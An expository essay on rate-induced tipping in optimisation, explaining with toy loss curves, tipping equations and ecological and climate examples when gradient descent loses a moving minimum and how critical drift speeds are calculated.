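# Rate-induced tipping when a loss landscape moves faster than training can track it

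## What does it mean for training to follow a moving target?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, in small steps that reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss itself often changes during training, though textbooks usually treat it as fixed. It can change because new data arrive, the tasks change, or the people running the training alter the objective. The best nearby setting of the parameters then moves as well. One failure that can follow is known in dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of systems that evolve in time, as rate-induced tipping. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) defines it as a system's inability to track a moving attracting state even though that state remains stable. Machine-learning researchers study changing losses under other headings, such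 as distribution drift, continual learning and curriculum learning.

### A loss with two valleys

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of the model's parameters. A large network has billions of parameters and nobody can draw its landscape, but with a single parameter x the landscape is a curve. Ding, Lavaei and Arcak (2019), in *Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima*, use one with two valleys:

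L(x) = x⁴/4 + 2x³/3 − x²/2 − 2x

Its slope factors into (x + 2)(x + 1)(x − 1), so the curve is level at three points. It has local minima at x = −2 and x = 1, where any small move raises the loss, and a hilltop between them at x = −1, where the loss is 1.08. The valley at x = 1 is deeper, with a loss of −1.58 compared with 0.67 at x = −2. The loss can be negative because only differences in height matter.

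Gradient descent is the rule that moves the parameter downhill. Each update computes the slope at the current point and subtracts a multiple of it:

new x = old x − η × slope

The multiplier η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and a start at −1.5, the slope is 0.625, the next point is −1.5625, and further updates settle at −2. A start at −0.9 goes the other way and settles at 1. The set of starting points from which training reaches a given minimum is that minimum's basin. Here, with small steps, everything left of −1 belongs to the left valley and everything right of −1 to the right valley. The proviso about small steps matters: from x = −3 with η = 0.3, a single update lands at −0.6, clean over the hilltop. Ding and colleagues avoid the complication by defining basins in the limit of infinitely small steps. (Network training adds another one, because each update estimates the slope from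 a small random batch of data, so the path is noisy.)

The barrier is how far the loss must rise to get from one valley to the other. It is 0.42 from the left minimum and 2.67 from the right. For real networks, researchers use a related measure, which *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) adopts from earlier work. They move in a straight line between the parameters of two trained networks with about the same loss, then subtract the average loss of the two endpoints from the highest loss along the way. If the result is near zero, the networks count as linearly connected. The toy curve (x + 1)²(x − 1)² in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) is a simple example. Both valleys have loss 0 and the top between them has loss 1, so the barrier is 1.

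A high barrier along the straight line between two points does not prove that every route between them has to climb. Two distant points may also be nearly the same network with its neurons listed in a different order. Kiss and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reordering the neurons of independently trained, very wide networks removed the barrier between them. In their own image classifiers, large barriers remained after reordering when the networks were narrow. Separate valleys like those in the two-valley curve can therefore occur in a network, but how often they hold different solutions is an empirical question.

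### How the landscape comes to move

The most familiar cause is drift in the data. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter language model on each year of web text in three collections, which begin in 2013 and run as late as 2025, and then tested each model on the other years. They report the excess loss, which is a model's loss on a test year minus the loss of the model trained on that year. It was smallest for neighbouring years, grew smoothly with the gap, and was larger when an older model was tested on newer text than the reverse. The same parameters therefore have different losses in the landscapes of different years. The experiment does not measure how far any minimum moved, because each model was trained independently. The drift was also uneven, and the sharpest yearly changes in the mix of web domains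 came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the public web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage.

This kind of drift affects training only if the data arrive in chronological order. If thirteen years of text are shuffled together, the loss landscape is fixed, because it is an average over all those years. The benchmark *TiC-LM* (2025) keeps the order and gives a language model the archive's monthly releases one at a time. Models trained only on new releases lost much of their performance on the old ones, so their parameters were moving as the data changed.

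A curriculum changes the landscape on purpose. In an early, much-cited example, Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained on simple shape-recognition and language problems, starting with the easy examples. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) reports that this improved learning speed and final performance. The idea came from continuation methods in optimisation, which *Curriculum Learning* (2021) describes as starting with a smoother objective that is easy to minimise and gradually transforming it into the real one. The hope is to reach a much better local minimum than training directly on the real objective would. But a minimum may disappear during the transformation. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025) argues that for neural networks no single control setting traces all the families of minima smoothly. If a minimum disappears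 partway through a schedule, training must go elsewhere no matter how slowly the schedule runs, so this failure is different from falling behind.

Designers also alter the loss function itself. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a short hidden code and rebuilds the input from it. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the KL term, on codes whose distribution departs from a fixed reference. Such models are prone to posterior collapse, in which the network makes no use of the code. A common remedy multiplies the penalty by a weight that starts at 0 and rises to its full value during training. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) analyses a version in which the weight grows by a fixed amount ε at every update until it reaches 1. *Var-JEPA* (2026) raises its penalty weights linearly over a chosen number of steps. In both cases, the duration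 of the increase can be changed without changing the initial or final loss.

In all these examples, the target changes independently of training. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) distinguishes this from drift that the model itself causes, as when a lender's decisions alter the credit scores of people it later judges. In that case, the speed of the change depends on what training does.

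### Gradual and abrupt shifts, frozen and moving landscapes

Because the duration of a change can be chosen freely, a gradual shift and an abrupt one can have the same start and end and differ only in how many steps they take. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) studies loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after training on many earlier ones. It creates both kinds of shift by blending an old task into a new one with a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1. An increment of 1 is an abrupt switch, while an increment of 0.02 takes fifty steps. The paper's everyday example is the word "sick", whose newer sense of "cool" spread while the older sense of "ill" remained in use. For two gradual shifts to differ only in speed, they must also pass through the same intermediate stages.

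The frozen landscape is the loss at one instant, held fixed. Ding and colleagues define basins by running gradient descent on the loss frozen at time t. A moving minimum is a local minimum of the frozen landscape, followed from one instant to the next. Lag is the distance between the current parameters and the moving minimum. Training tracks the moving minimum if the lag stays small and the parameters stay inside the minimum's basin.

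The two-valley curve shows why both conditions matter. If the whole curve moves sideways without changing shape, both valleys exist throughout. Parameters that trail the left minimum by 1.1 are still in its basin if they are to its left, and will slide back down, but if they are to its right, they have crossed the hilltop and will descend into the other valley.

If the curve jumps 1.5 to the left while the parameter rests at −2, the left minimum moves to −3.5, the hilltop to −2.5 and the right minimum to −0.5. The parameter is now to the right of the hilltop, so gradient descent takes it to −0.5. A jump of 0.9 would have left it in the original basin. Liu and Mou offer a similar intuition for networks, that an abrupt change of task may leave the parameters trapped in a poor minimum of the new landscape, whereas a gradual one can keep them in the basin they started in. In the toy case the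 parameter ends up in the deeper valley, so losing the original minimum does not always give a worse result.

### Two clocks

Whether a change counts as fast depends on how much training happens while it unfolds. The change can be measured in days, months or stream steps, and the training in updates. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tests methods on data that arrive at a fixed rate, however long a method takes to train. A method k times slower than the stream updates the model once every k stream steps. In the paper's example of a stream of 350,000 tweets a minute, a method that needs ten minutes to train on one minute of tweets faces about 3.1 million new ones by the time it finishes. When the protocol was applied to 39 million time-stamped photographs, a low-compute baseline that simply stored and replayed recent examples beat every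 more elaborate method tested. Slow methods in that test skip data as well as updating late, so the result does not isolate lag, but it does show that method rankings can depend on how many updates each method completes as the data arrive.

If the minimum moves a distance v per day and training makes u updates per day, the drift speed is v/u per update. If the minimum moves a total distance D in a straight line at constant speed over N updates, the drift speed is D/N, so spreading the same shift over 10,000 updates instead of 1,000 makes the drift one tenth as fast. For the autoencoder, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 over 10,000 updates gives ε = 0.0001, and raising it over 1,000 updates gives ε = 0.001.

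That last conversion gives the speed of the schedule, but the minimum can move at a different speed. Suppose a schedule blends an old quadratic loss, with its minimum at 0, into a new one with its minimum at 1, and the new one curves nine times as sharply. After a tenth of the schedule, the minimum has covered half the distance. Making the schedule ten times longer still makes the minimum move a tenth as fast at every stage, but even an evenly spaced schedule can move the minimum much faster at some stages than at others.

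Training can also be made to keep up with a moving target by updating the lagging part more often. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) found that early in training, the encoder, which produces the codes, lagged far behind the target set by the decoder, which rebuilds the inputs. Ordinary training then ended in the collapsed solution. The model avoided collapse when they gave the encoder many more updates for each decoder update. The target moved without an outside schedule, because each part's updates changed the other's loss landscape.

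In the sliding curve example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a total slide of 1.5 to the left, each update near the left minimum closes about 30% of the lag. If the slide takes 10,000 updates, the lag settles at roughly 0.0005. If it takes 1,000, the curve drifts ten times as fast and the lag is ten times as large, roughly 0.005, but the parameter stays in the same valley. If it takes only ten, the lag is no longer proportional to the drift speed. Calculating each update in turn shows that the parameter crosses the hilltop at the tenth and goes on to the other valley.

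Ding and colleagues found the same kind of switch when they moved the curve back and forth. In their equation, a constant α, which they call inertia, slows training, so tripling α amounts to moving the landscape three times as fast per unit of training. A solution that started in the left valley stayed there at α = 0.1, ended in the right valley at α = 0.3, and tracked neither at α = 0.8. By contrast, *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse (2019)* reports that slowly raising the penalty weight reduced collapse at first, but with the model's noise level held fixed, training eventually fell back to the collapsed solution. When does slower change affect only how far training lags, and when does it affect which valley training ends in?

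## How can a minimum that never disappears be lost?

The two-valley curve kept both valleys throughout its slide, yet a fast enough slide left the parameter in the wrong one. The theory that explains this comes mostly from climate science and ecology, where systems change continuously rather than in discrete updates. Its equations give dx/dt, the velocity of a state x, in terms of x and outside conditions. If x is a single number, the state always moves downhill on some curve, so the picture of valleys still applies. A valley floor is a stable state, and a hilltop is a threshold between two basins.

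### Three causes of tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2018, a corrected version of a 2012 paper) sorts sudden changes of state into three kinds by their cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the stable state disappears or becomes unstable when an outside condition passes a critical level. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting points. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system over a threshold. Rate-induced tipping can occur without a bifurcation or noise, when the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

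One equation can produce all three:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here λ and μ are external conditions. When μ is positive, there is a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and a threshold at x = −λ + √μ. In bifurcation-induced tipping, μ falls to zero and the two points merge and vanish, leaving no stable state no matter how slowly μ fell. In noise-induced tipping, λ and μ stay fixed, but a run of random kicks to the right carries x over the threshold.

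Now suppose μ stays fixed and λ rises. The stable state and the threshold both move left, always 2√μ apart, and the shape of the landscape doesn't change. But the system takes time to follow the stable state, so it lags to the right, where the threshold is approaching. If λ rises fast enough, the threshold overtakes the system. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fast shift of the whole landscape while the system stays roughly where it was.

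Slower change prevents rate-induced tipping, but it does not help when the stable state vanishes. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, stress that bifurcation-induced tipping happens at any speed of passage through the critical level. Ashwin and colleagues even sketch a case in which slow passage causes tipping and fast passage avoids it. Fast passage can avoid tipping if a stable state exists again beyond the critical level and conditions reach that range before the system has moved far.

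Ashwin and colleagues also found all three kinds of tipping in a simple climate model. Its only variable is the average surface temperature of an ocean. Absorbing sunlight raises this temperature, and radiating heat lowers it. Colder conditions produce more ice, which reflects more sunlight. When they steadily reduced the incoming sunlight, the warm stable state vanished. When they added random forcing instead, the temperature eventually fell past the threshold. Finally, they moved two constants that govern reflection from one pair of values to another, along a path on which the warm state always existed. The temperature returned to the warm state when the rate constant for this shift was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19. The model is far too simple to locate the real climate's limits, but it shows that the three mechanisms can coexist in one system.

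### A minimum that drifts at constant speed

The standard example sets μ = 1:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

The stable state is at −1 − λ and the threshold at 1 − λ. Let λ grow at a constant rate r, so that λ = rt and the valley moves left at speed r. The calculation becomes easy in co-moving coordinates, which travel with the valley. Put y = x + λ. The valley floor is then always at y = −1 and the hilltop always at y = 1. The rate of change of y is the sum of the rates of x and λ, so

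dy/dt = y² − 1 + r

In these coordinates the landscape stands still, and the drift appears as a constant push of strength r to the right. The state can rest only where dy/dt is zero, at y = −√(1 − r) or y = +√(1 − r), and the negative one is stable. With r = 0.5 it lies at −0.71, so the state trails the valley floor by 0.29. The lag grows to 0.5 at r = 0.75 and 0.9 at r = 0.99.

Meanwhile the unstable resting point moves in from the other side. At r = 1 the two meet at y = 0, and above that there is no resting point. The state then keeps moving right relative to the landscape, crosses the hilltop and runs off to infinity, because this curve has no second valley. Yet every frozen landscape along the way has the same, equally deep valley. Ashwin and colleagues warn against confusing this with bifurcation-induced tipping, in which two resting points also merge. Here r does not vary in time,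 and the valley still exists above r = 1, but the state can no longer track it.

Without drift, a state at position y between the valley floor and the hilltop slides left at speed 1 − y². This speed is greatest halfway up, where the valley wall is steepest, and its value there, 1, is the critical rate. If the valley moves faster than that, it leaves the state behind wherever on the wall the state is.

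An estimate based only on the valley floor would greatly overstate how fast the valley can move before the state is lost. Close to the floor, the state's return speed is about twice its lag. If that held all the way to the hilltop, at a distance of 2, the state could keep up with a valley moving at speed 4. Ashwin and colleagues describe such estimates with a tipping radius, the lag at which a linear approximation counts the state as lost. For this curve, they must shrink the radius from 2 to 0.5 to get the right answer, because the pull weakens away from the floor. They see no exact way to choose the radius for nonlinear systems in general, since it may depend on the shape of the basin and on the path that conditions take.

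The critical rate also depends on where the state starts. A state that starts past the halfway point, at some y₀ between 0 and 1, is already close to the threshold, and its critical rate is only 1 − y₀². For instance, a state that starts at y₀ = 0.5 is lost if the drift is faster than 0.75.

Just above the critical rate, tipping is slow. Solving the equation for a state that starts on the valley floor shows that at r = 1.01 the state takes about 29 units of time to reach the hilltop, while the valley travels about 30 units of distance. At r = 2 the state takes about 1.6 units of time and the valley travels 3.1 units of distance. If the drift stops before the state reaches the hilltop, the state slides back to the valley floor.

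### A shift that comes to an end

Many changes do come to an end. Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, study the same equation with a smooth ramp that takes λ from 0 to 3:

dλ/dt = rλ(3 − λ)

The ramp starts gently, is fastest at λ = 1.5 and levels off near 3. Doubling r makes the same ramp take half as long. Slyman and Jones credit Perryman with the critical value, r = 4/3, at which the solution is a straight line, x = −1 − λ/3. Along this line x changes at the rate −(4/9)λ(3 − λ), and substituting the line into (x + λ)² − 1 gives the same expression. As λ goes from 0 to 3, x goes from −1 to −2, the hilltop's final position. At smaller r the state reaches the final valley floor at −4, and at larger r it diverges to infinity.

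The ramp's peak speed is 9r/4, which equals 3 at the critical value of r, three times the steady limit of 1. But the valley moves faster than that limit for only about 1.15 units of time, and training can keep tracking it through such a brief excess.

The straight-line solution works for a ramp of any total size D above 2. It gives a critical value of r = 4/(D(D − 2)) and a peak speed of D/(D − 2).

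| Total shift D | Critical r | Peak speed at that r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | none | no speed causes tipping |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

For very large shifts, the peak speed needed for tipping approaches 1, the limit for steady drift. As D falls towards 2, this speed grows without bound, and below 2 the state is safe even if the shift is instantaneous. The state starts at x = −1, where its velocity is (λ − 1)² − 1. This is zero or negative for every λ between 0 and 2, so the state can never move to the right of where it started. The hilltop approaches from the right and stops at 1 − D, which is still to the right of −1 if D is less than 2, so it never reaches the state.

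*Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves a similar result for a population whose habitat moves. Under fairly general assumptions about the habitat and how it shifts, if the habitat moves far enough, there is some speed of movement that causes tipping.

Whether the state tips depends on the shape of the schedule as well as its maximum speed. If λ goes from 0 to 3 at constant speed and then stops, the state tips at any speed above about 2.16, but it can avoid tipping on a smooth ramp whose speed peaks at nearly 3.

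Noise lowers these limits. When Slyman and Jones added random disturbances to the ramp, the system could tip well below r = 4/3, and it tipped much more often than the same noise would have caused without the ramp. They support this partly by proof and partly by simulation, for fairly weak noise. The trailing state is closer to the threshold, so a smaller disturbance is enough to tip it. Network training is also noisy, so there is reason to treat a critical rate calculated without noise as an upper limit.

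In *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, Yoshioka (2026) exactly solves a model of a population with an Allee effect, meaning that it shrinks once its density falls below a threshold. The threshold varies over time. Whether the population dies out depends on how an integral over the threshold's whole history compares with a number set by the initial population, not on the threshold's value at any single moment. In one test, the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in a habitat that could support a population of 1. A population that started at 0.40, four times the initial threshold, still died out.

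In that model the stable state, a full habitat, stays fixed while the threshold moves and overtakes populations that are still growing towards the full habitat. Developing cells can be in a similar position. Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2014), in *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, simulated a cell that can settle into either of two states because two of its genes suppress each other, and they varied the conditions before the cell had settled. They distinguish pursuits, in which the cell's state follows a moving attractor (a stable state that draws in its surroundings), from captures, in which it enters another attractor's basin. The basin a cell starts in therefore need not determine its fate. The image behind the model dates from 1957, when the biologist Conrad Waddington drew a developing cell as a ball on a surface of valleys, with ropes underneath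 that pull the surface into new shapes. But Verd and colleagues cite work suggesting that in many real cell-fate decisions the old valley disappears first, and in those cases the speed of change need not cause the switch.

### Predicting tipping from frozen landscapes

Most systems have no exact solution, and trying every possible speed is laborious. Several theorems are therefore meant to predict tipping from the frozen landscapes alone. They build on the result that a system tracks its stable state if that state exists along the whole path and conditions change slowly enough. Kiers and Jones (2018) derive this result in *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* from a standard theorem that holds for any number of variables. The result doesn't specify how slow the change must be, which depends on the system.

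Whether faster change can cause tipping depends on where the thresholds move. Wieczorek and colleagues use a property called threshold instability. Roughly, a stable state has this property if the threshold, at some point along the path of changing conditions, passes through a position that the stable state occupies at another point on the path. In the quadratic example, this requires a shift larger than 2, so that the hilltop reaches the valley floor's starting position. Wieczorek and colleagues prove that threshold instability is enough for tipping to occur in any number of dimensions, given some technical conditions on the threshold and on how the change levels off.

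The idea is practical because it needs only the frozen system. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) applies a closely related test, called basin instability, to a model of plants and herbivores. The herbivores thrive if the plants' growth rate rises slowly, but if it rises too fast, the plants become overgrown before the herbivores can respond. Overgrown plants are harder to graze and less nutritious, so grazing falls and the plants grow further. The herbivores die out even though the state in which both coexist is available throughout.

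Tipping can depend as much on the timing within a path as on the overall speed. Kiers and Jones show that if the stable state's position at one moment lies in another stable state's basin at a later moment, some schedule along the same path will cause tipping. That schedule moves quickly between the two moments and slowly elsewhere. If the stable state's initial position lies in another stable state's basin at the end of the path, speeding up the original schedule is enough to cause tipping.

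The quadratic example shows why these two cases differ. Suppose λ goes from 0 to 3 and back. If it does so almost instantly, the state barely moves and is still in its valley afterwards. If λ jumps to 3 and stays there for a while, the state escapes before λ returns. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek studied such reversals in their ecosystem model. Some came too late to prevent a collapse, and others caused one.

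In one dimension, the system also tracks the stable state at every speed if each earlier position of that state, including the limiting ones, lies in its basin at every later time. Shifts smaller than 2 in the quadratic example meet this condition. Kiers and Jones found that the condition does not rule out tipping with two variables. In their counterexample, the stable state moves by 0.65 while its basin extends 0.71 back toward the old position, so that position remains in the basin throughout. The system followed the stable state at r = 1 but diverged to infinity at r = 5.

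The difference arises because a state in a basin on a line can only move towards the stable point, while in a plane it can move away for a time before coming back, and a moving boundary can cross it on the way. Kiers and Jones offer a stronger condition that excludes tipping in any number of dimensions. It requires a region around the stable state that never shrinks as conditions change, whose boundary the system always crosses inwards, and that ends up inside the final basin. The system can then never leave that region. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in concrete examples, except in a special class of systems in which an increase in one variable never slows the growth of another. A neural network has many parameters, so checking that its old minimum is still in the right basin would not by itself show that fast change is safe.

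Some systems have several critical rates. The smooth ramps in the quadratic example have only one, with tracking below it and tipping above it. Writing y as a function of λ instead of time shows that a larger r weakens the pull towards the valley at every stage, so a ramp that causes tipping at one value of r also does so at every larger one. Hastings and colleagues state the same rule for transitions between steady states in general, with exceptions only for periodic and chaotic behaviour, where the outcome can depend on the state's position in its cycle. This seems too broad, because O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found several critical rates in their ecosystem model for a shift that begins from a steady state, when they combined fast changes with passage close to or through a bifurcation.

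In the discrete-time system of *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026), the state tracks below one rate and tips above another, and between those rates the outcome depends fractally on the rate. In that range, slowing down slightly could make a safe run tip. Tipping has been proved to exist for the moving habitat, but *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* leaves open whether the critical rate is unique.

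### Temporary and permanent losses

Wieczorek and colleagues distinguish irreversible tipping, in which the system moves to another stable state and stays there, from reversible tipping, in which it makes a large excursion and then returns. Certain nerve cells tip reversibly. They adapt to a slowly rising voltage even when it becomes very high, but fire if it rises fast enough.

Reversible tipping can happen without a rival basin, but it requires more than one variable. Ashwin and colleagues illustrate it with a system that has one fast and one slow variable. Under fixed conditions, the fast variable quickly settles onto a curve with an attracting part and a repelling part, which meet at a fold. The stable state lies on the attracting part, and steady drift in the conditions moves the system along the curve towards the fold. Above a critical drift rate, the system reaches the fold and the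 fast variable moves rapidly away from the curve. In the simplest version, the critical rate is 0.5 in the limit where the fast variable is much faster than the slow one. Other versions have a critical rate even though the stable state attracts every starting point under fixed conditions. Such a system returns to the stable state once conditions stop changing.

A small change to a model can turn a temporary collapse into a permanent one. Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, start from an earlier model of predators and prey in a deteriorating habitat. When the habitat declined too quickly in that model, both populations collapsed almost to nothing but later recovered, because extinction was not a stable state. Hennessy and colleagues added an Allee effect, so that prey below a certain density decline to zero. Extinction then has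 its own basin of attraction, and populations that tip into it do not recover.

Their version is simple enough to yield an explicit critical rate:

critical r ≈ (1 − a)(2 − a)δ/2

The margin δ measures how far conditions start from the point where coexistence becomes unstable. With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the critical rate is about 0.019. The paper's plots show the populations tracking the coexistence state at r = 0.01 and tipping at r = 0.03. The formula is an approximation for small δ, again in the limit of a very large separation between fast and slow variables. Under it, halving the margin halves the critical rate, even though the change in habitat moves conditions away from the unstable point.

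### Does a growing lag count as tipping?

Researchers have changed the definition of rate-induced tipping as they have found awkward cases. Under the first definition, a system tipped if it strayed more than a fixed distance from the moving stable state. A later definition applies when conditions eventually level off. The system starts in the distant past at the stable state's old position, and it has tipped if it fails to converge to the state's new position.

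Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, object that this test gives the wrong answer when the change never ends. Under steady drift the lag does not shrink to zero, even at a harmless speed. At r = 0.5 in the standard example it settles at 0.29 and stays there, so the system would count as having tipped at every nonzero speed. Their clearest counterexample is

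dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt))

The frozen system has a single stable state, at e^(rt), which attracts every starting point. As that state accelerates away, each solution's lag behind it approaches r/(1 + r) times e^(rt), which grows without limit. But nothing sudden happens at any value of r, and all solutions converge to one another.

Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau propose looking at that convergence instead. At low speeds, a special solution trails behind the stable state, and nearby solutions approach it over time. Tipping occurs at the rate where this solution stops attracting nearby solutions or ceases to exist. In the standard example, this rate is r = 1, the correct value. They also apply the idea to a cubic system with two stable states moving at the same speed. Above a critical rate of about 0.385, the solution trailing one stable state disappears, while the solution trailing the other remains.

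Kuehn and Longo showed earlier that the two definitions agree for a single variable when conditions level off, under some further assumptions. Nobody had established this for several variables when Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau wrote. Reversible tipping is hard to detect from the end of a run, because the system finishes in the same place whether the rate is above or below the critical rate. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore examine the system exactly at the critical rate, where it approaches a state that is not an attractor, as the quadratic system does when it ends balanced on the hilltop.

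This dispute matters for training on a continuous stream of data, where the drift may never stop. A persistent lag, even a growing one, is not enough to show that training has tipped. A change in what the parameters converge towards as the drift speed increases would be stronger evidence.

### When a slow input moves the state quickly

As with the blended quadratic loss earlier, the stable state can move at a very different speed from the input, and tipping depends on the stable state's speed. Ashwin and colleagues write the stable state's velocity as the distance it moves per unit of input multiplied by how fast the input changes. If the standard example contained 100λ in place of λ, the valley would move 100 units for each unit of λ, and the critical rate for steady drift in λ would fall from 1 to 0.01, which is very slow compared with how quickly the system settles. Wieczorek and colleagues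 give this as the reason tipping can occur even when the input changes much more slowly than the system converges to a fixed stable state.

*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) describes the competition between drift and recovery in systems that move in steps. Near the stable state and without noise, the next lag is roughly the current lag multiplied by a factor that describes the pull back toward that state, plus the distance the state moves during the step. This linear rule explains the proportional lag in the slower runs of the sliding-curve example. Tipping comes from two things the rule omits, the edge of the basin and the weaker pull further from the minimum.

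## Does gradient descent lose a moving minimum in this way?

On the two-valley curve it does, and a short calculation gives the speed at which it happens. Ding and colleagues swing the curve from side to side by b sin t, so the minima are at −2 + b sin t and 1 + b sin t, with the hilltop at −1 + b sin t. The parameter follows

dx/dt = −(1/α) × (slope of the loss at x and time t)

This is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. In many applications the solution cannot jump, so at each time step the method minimises the current loss plus a penalty of α/(2Δt) times the squared distance from the previous solution. Shrinking the time step Δt to zero gives the equation above. Although α is called inertia, it gives the parameter no momentum, so the parameter stops wherever the slope is zero.

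Going back from the flow to steps of length Δt gives ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η = Δt/α. If training makes u updates per unit of time, then Δt = 1/u and

1/α = η × u

So 1/α measures how far training can move per unit of time on a given slope. With η = 0.1, α = 0.1 gives 100 updates per unit of time, and α = 0.3 gives about 33.

### A speed limit for each valley

Ding and colleagues report what the parameter does at several settings, but they do not calculate a critical speed. One follows from their equation by the same route as in the quadratic example. In co-moving coordinates, y = x − b sin t, the equation becomes

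dy/dt = −(1/α)(y + 2)(y + 1)(y − 1) − b cos t

The first term is the pull of the frozen landscape and the second is the push from its motion. Suppose for a moment that the landscape moves left at a constant speed v. The push is then +v, and the parameter can rest only where

(y + 2)(y + 1)(y − 1) = αv

Between the left minimum and the hilltop, the left-hand side rises from zero to 0.631 at y = −1.55 and falls back to zero. If αv is below 0.631, the parameter has a resting point on the wall and trails the minimum at a fixed distance. If αv is above 0.631, the parameter has no resting point and crosses the hilltop, so the critical speed for the left valley is 0.631/α.

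A parameter in the right valley can escape when the landscape moves right, because it then trails up the right side of the hill between the valleys. The steepest slope on that side is 2.113, at y = 0.22, so the critical speed is 2.113/α. For either valley, drift in the opposite direction never causes an escape in gradient flow, because the parameter trails up an outer wall, which gets steeper without limit.

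In the swinging curve, the speed varies and peaks at b in each direction. The comparison with the paper's four runs follows.

| α | Peak speed b | Left limit, 0.631/α | Right limit, 2.113/α | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.31 | 21.1 | stays in the left valley |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.31 | 21.1 | ends in the right valley |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.10 | 7.04 | ends in the right valley |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.79 | 2.64 | tracks neither |

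All four outcomes fit. At α = 0.8 the landscape moves too fast for the parameter to stay in either valley, so it cannot settle in the right one after leaving the left one. The timing at α = 0.3 also fits, since the leftward speed exceeds 2.10 between t = 0.64π and t = 1.36π, and Ding and colleagues see the jump at about 0.85π. But four runs are a coarse test, because any left limit between 0.5/α and 1.0/α and any right limit between 1.5/α and 4/α would give the same table.

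### Exceeding the limit is not enough

To leave the left valley, the parameter has to pass y = −1.55, where the pull is strongest. If the landscape never moves left faster than 0.631/α, the pull at that point always exceeds the push, so the parameter cannot get past. Exceeding this speed does not guarantee escape, because the landscape may not stay above it for long enough, as with the smooth ramp in the quadratic example.

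Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, calculated how far the peak speed must exceed the steady limit to cause tipping when a landscape slides without changing shape and its speed rises to a single peak. To a first approximation, the required excess is larger if the speed peaks more sharply, and smaller if the wall's slope falls off more quickly on either side of its steepest point. For the swinging curve at α = 0.1, their formula gives a threshold peak speed of about 6.7 instead of 6.31. At b = 6.5, the landscape spends about half a unit of time per swing above the steady limit, and the parameter stays in the left valley.

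The gap can be much wider for a short shift. For the earlier curve that slides 1.5 to the left and stops, with η = 0.1, the steady limit is 0.063 per update, so any slide that takes fewer than 24 updates exceeds it. But when the updates are computed one by one, the parameter leaves the valley only if the slide takes 11 updates or fewer. At 12 updates, the curve moves at about twice the steady limit, and the parameter still returns to the left minimum once the curve stops.

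### The rule per update, and where it breaks down

Dividing the critical speed by the number of updates per unit of time gives a rule for gradient descent:

critical drift per update = η × steepest slope on the wall between the minimum and the hilltop

With η = 0.1, the limit is 0.063 for the left valley and 0.211 for the right one. Doubling the learning rate doubles the limit, which gives the same margin as spreading the shift over twice as many updates.

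The rule depends on how steep the wall is, not how high. Stretching a valley to twice its width leaves the barrier unchanged but halves every slope and therefore the critical speed. The barriers that researchers measure between trained networks therefore give only partial information. The steepest slope must be at least the barrier divided by the distance to the hilltop. For the left valley, this lower bound is 0.42, and the true steepest slope is 0.63.

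Ding and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds in any number of dimensions. They assume that everywhere within a distance r of the moving minimum, the slope pulls the parameters towards the minimum with a strength of at least c times their distance from it. If the parameters start within r and the minimum never moves faster than c × r/α, they stay within r. For the left valley, the best choice is r = 0.45 with c = 1.40, which gives a guaranteed speed of 0.631/α. This equals the critical speed because, in one dimension, the parameters can fall behind the minimum in only one direction.

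With more parameters, the guaranteed speed can be lower than the speed at which training would fail. The strength c has to hold in every direction, so the flattest direction sets it, even if the minimum moves only along a steep one. In a bowl whose curvature is 100 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, c can be no more than 0.01, and the guaranteed speed may be thousands of times too low. A true critical speed for steady drift depends on the direction of the drift, because the slope has to cancel the push in every coordinate at once, and steepness along one axis does not offset drift along another.

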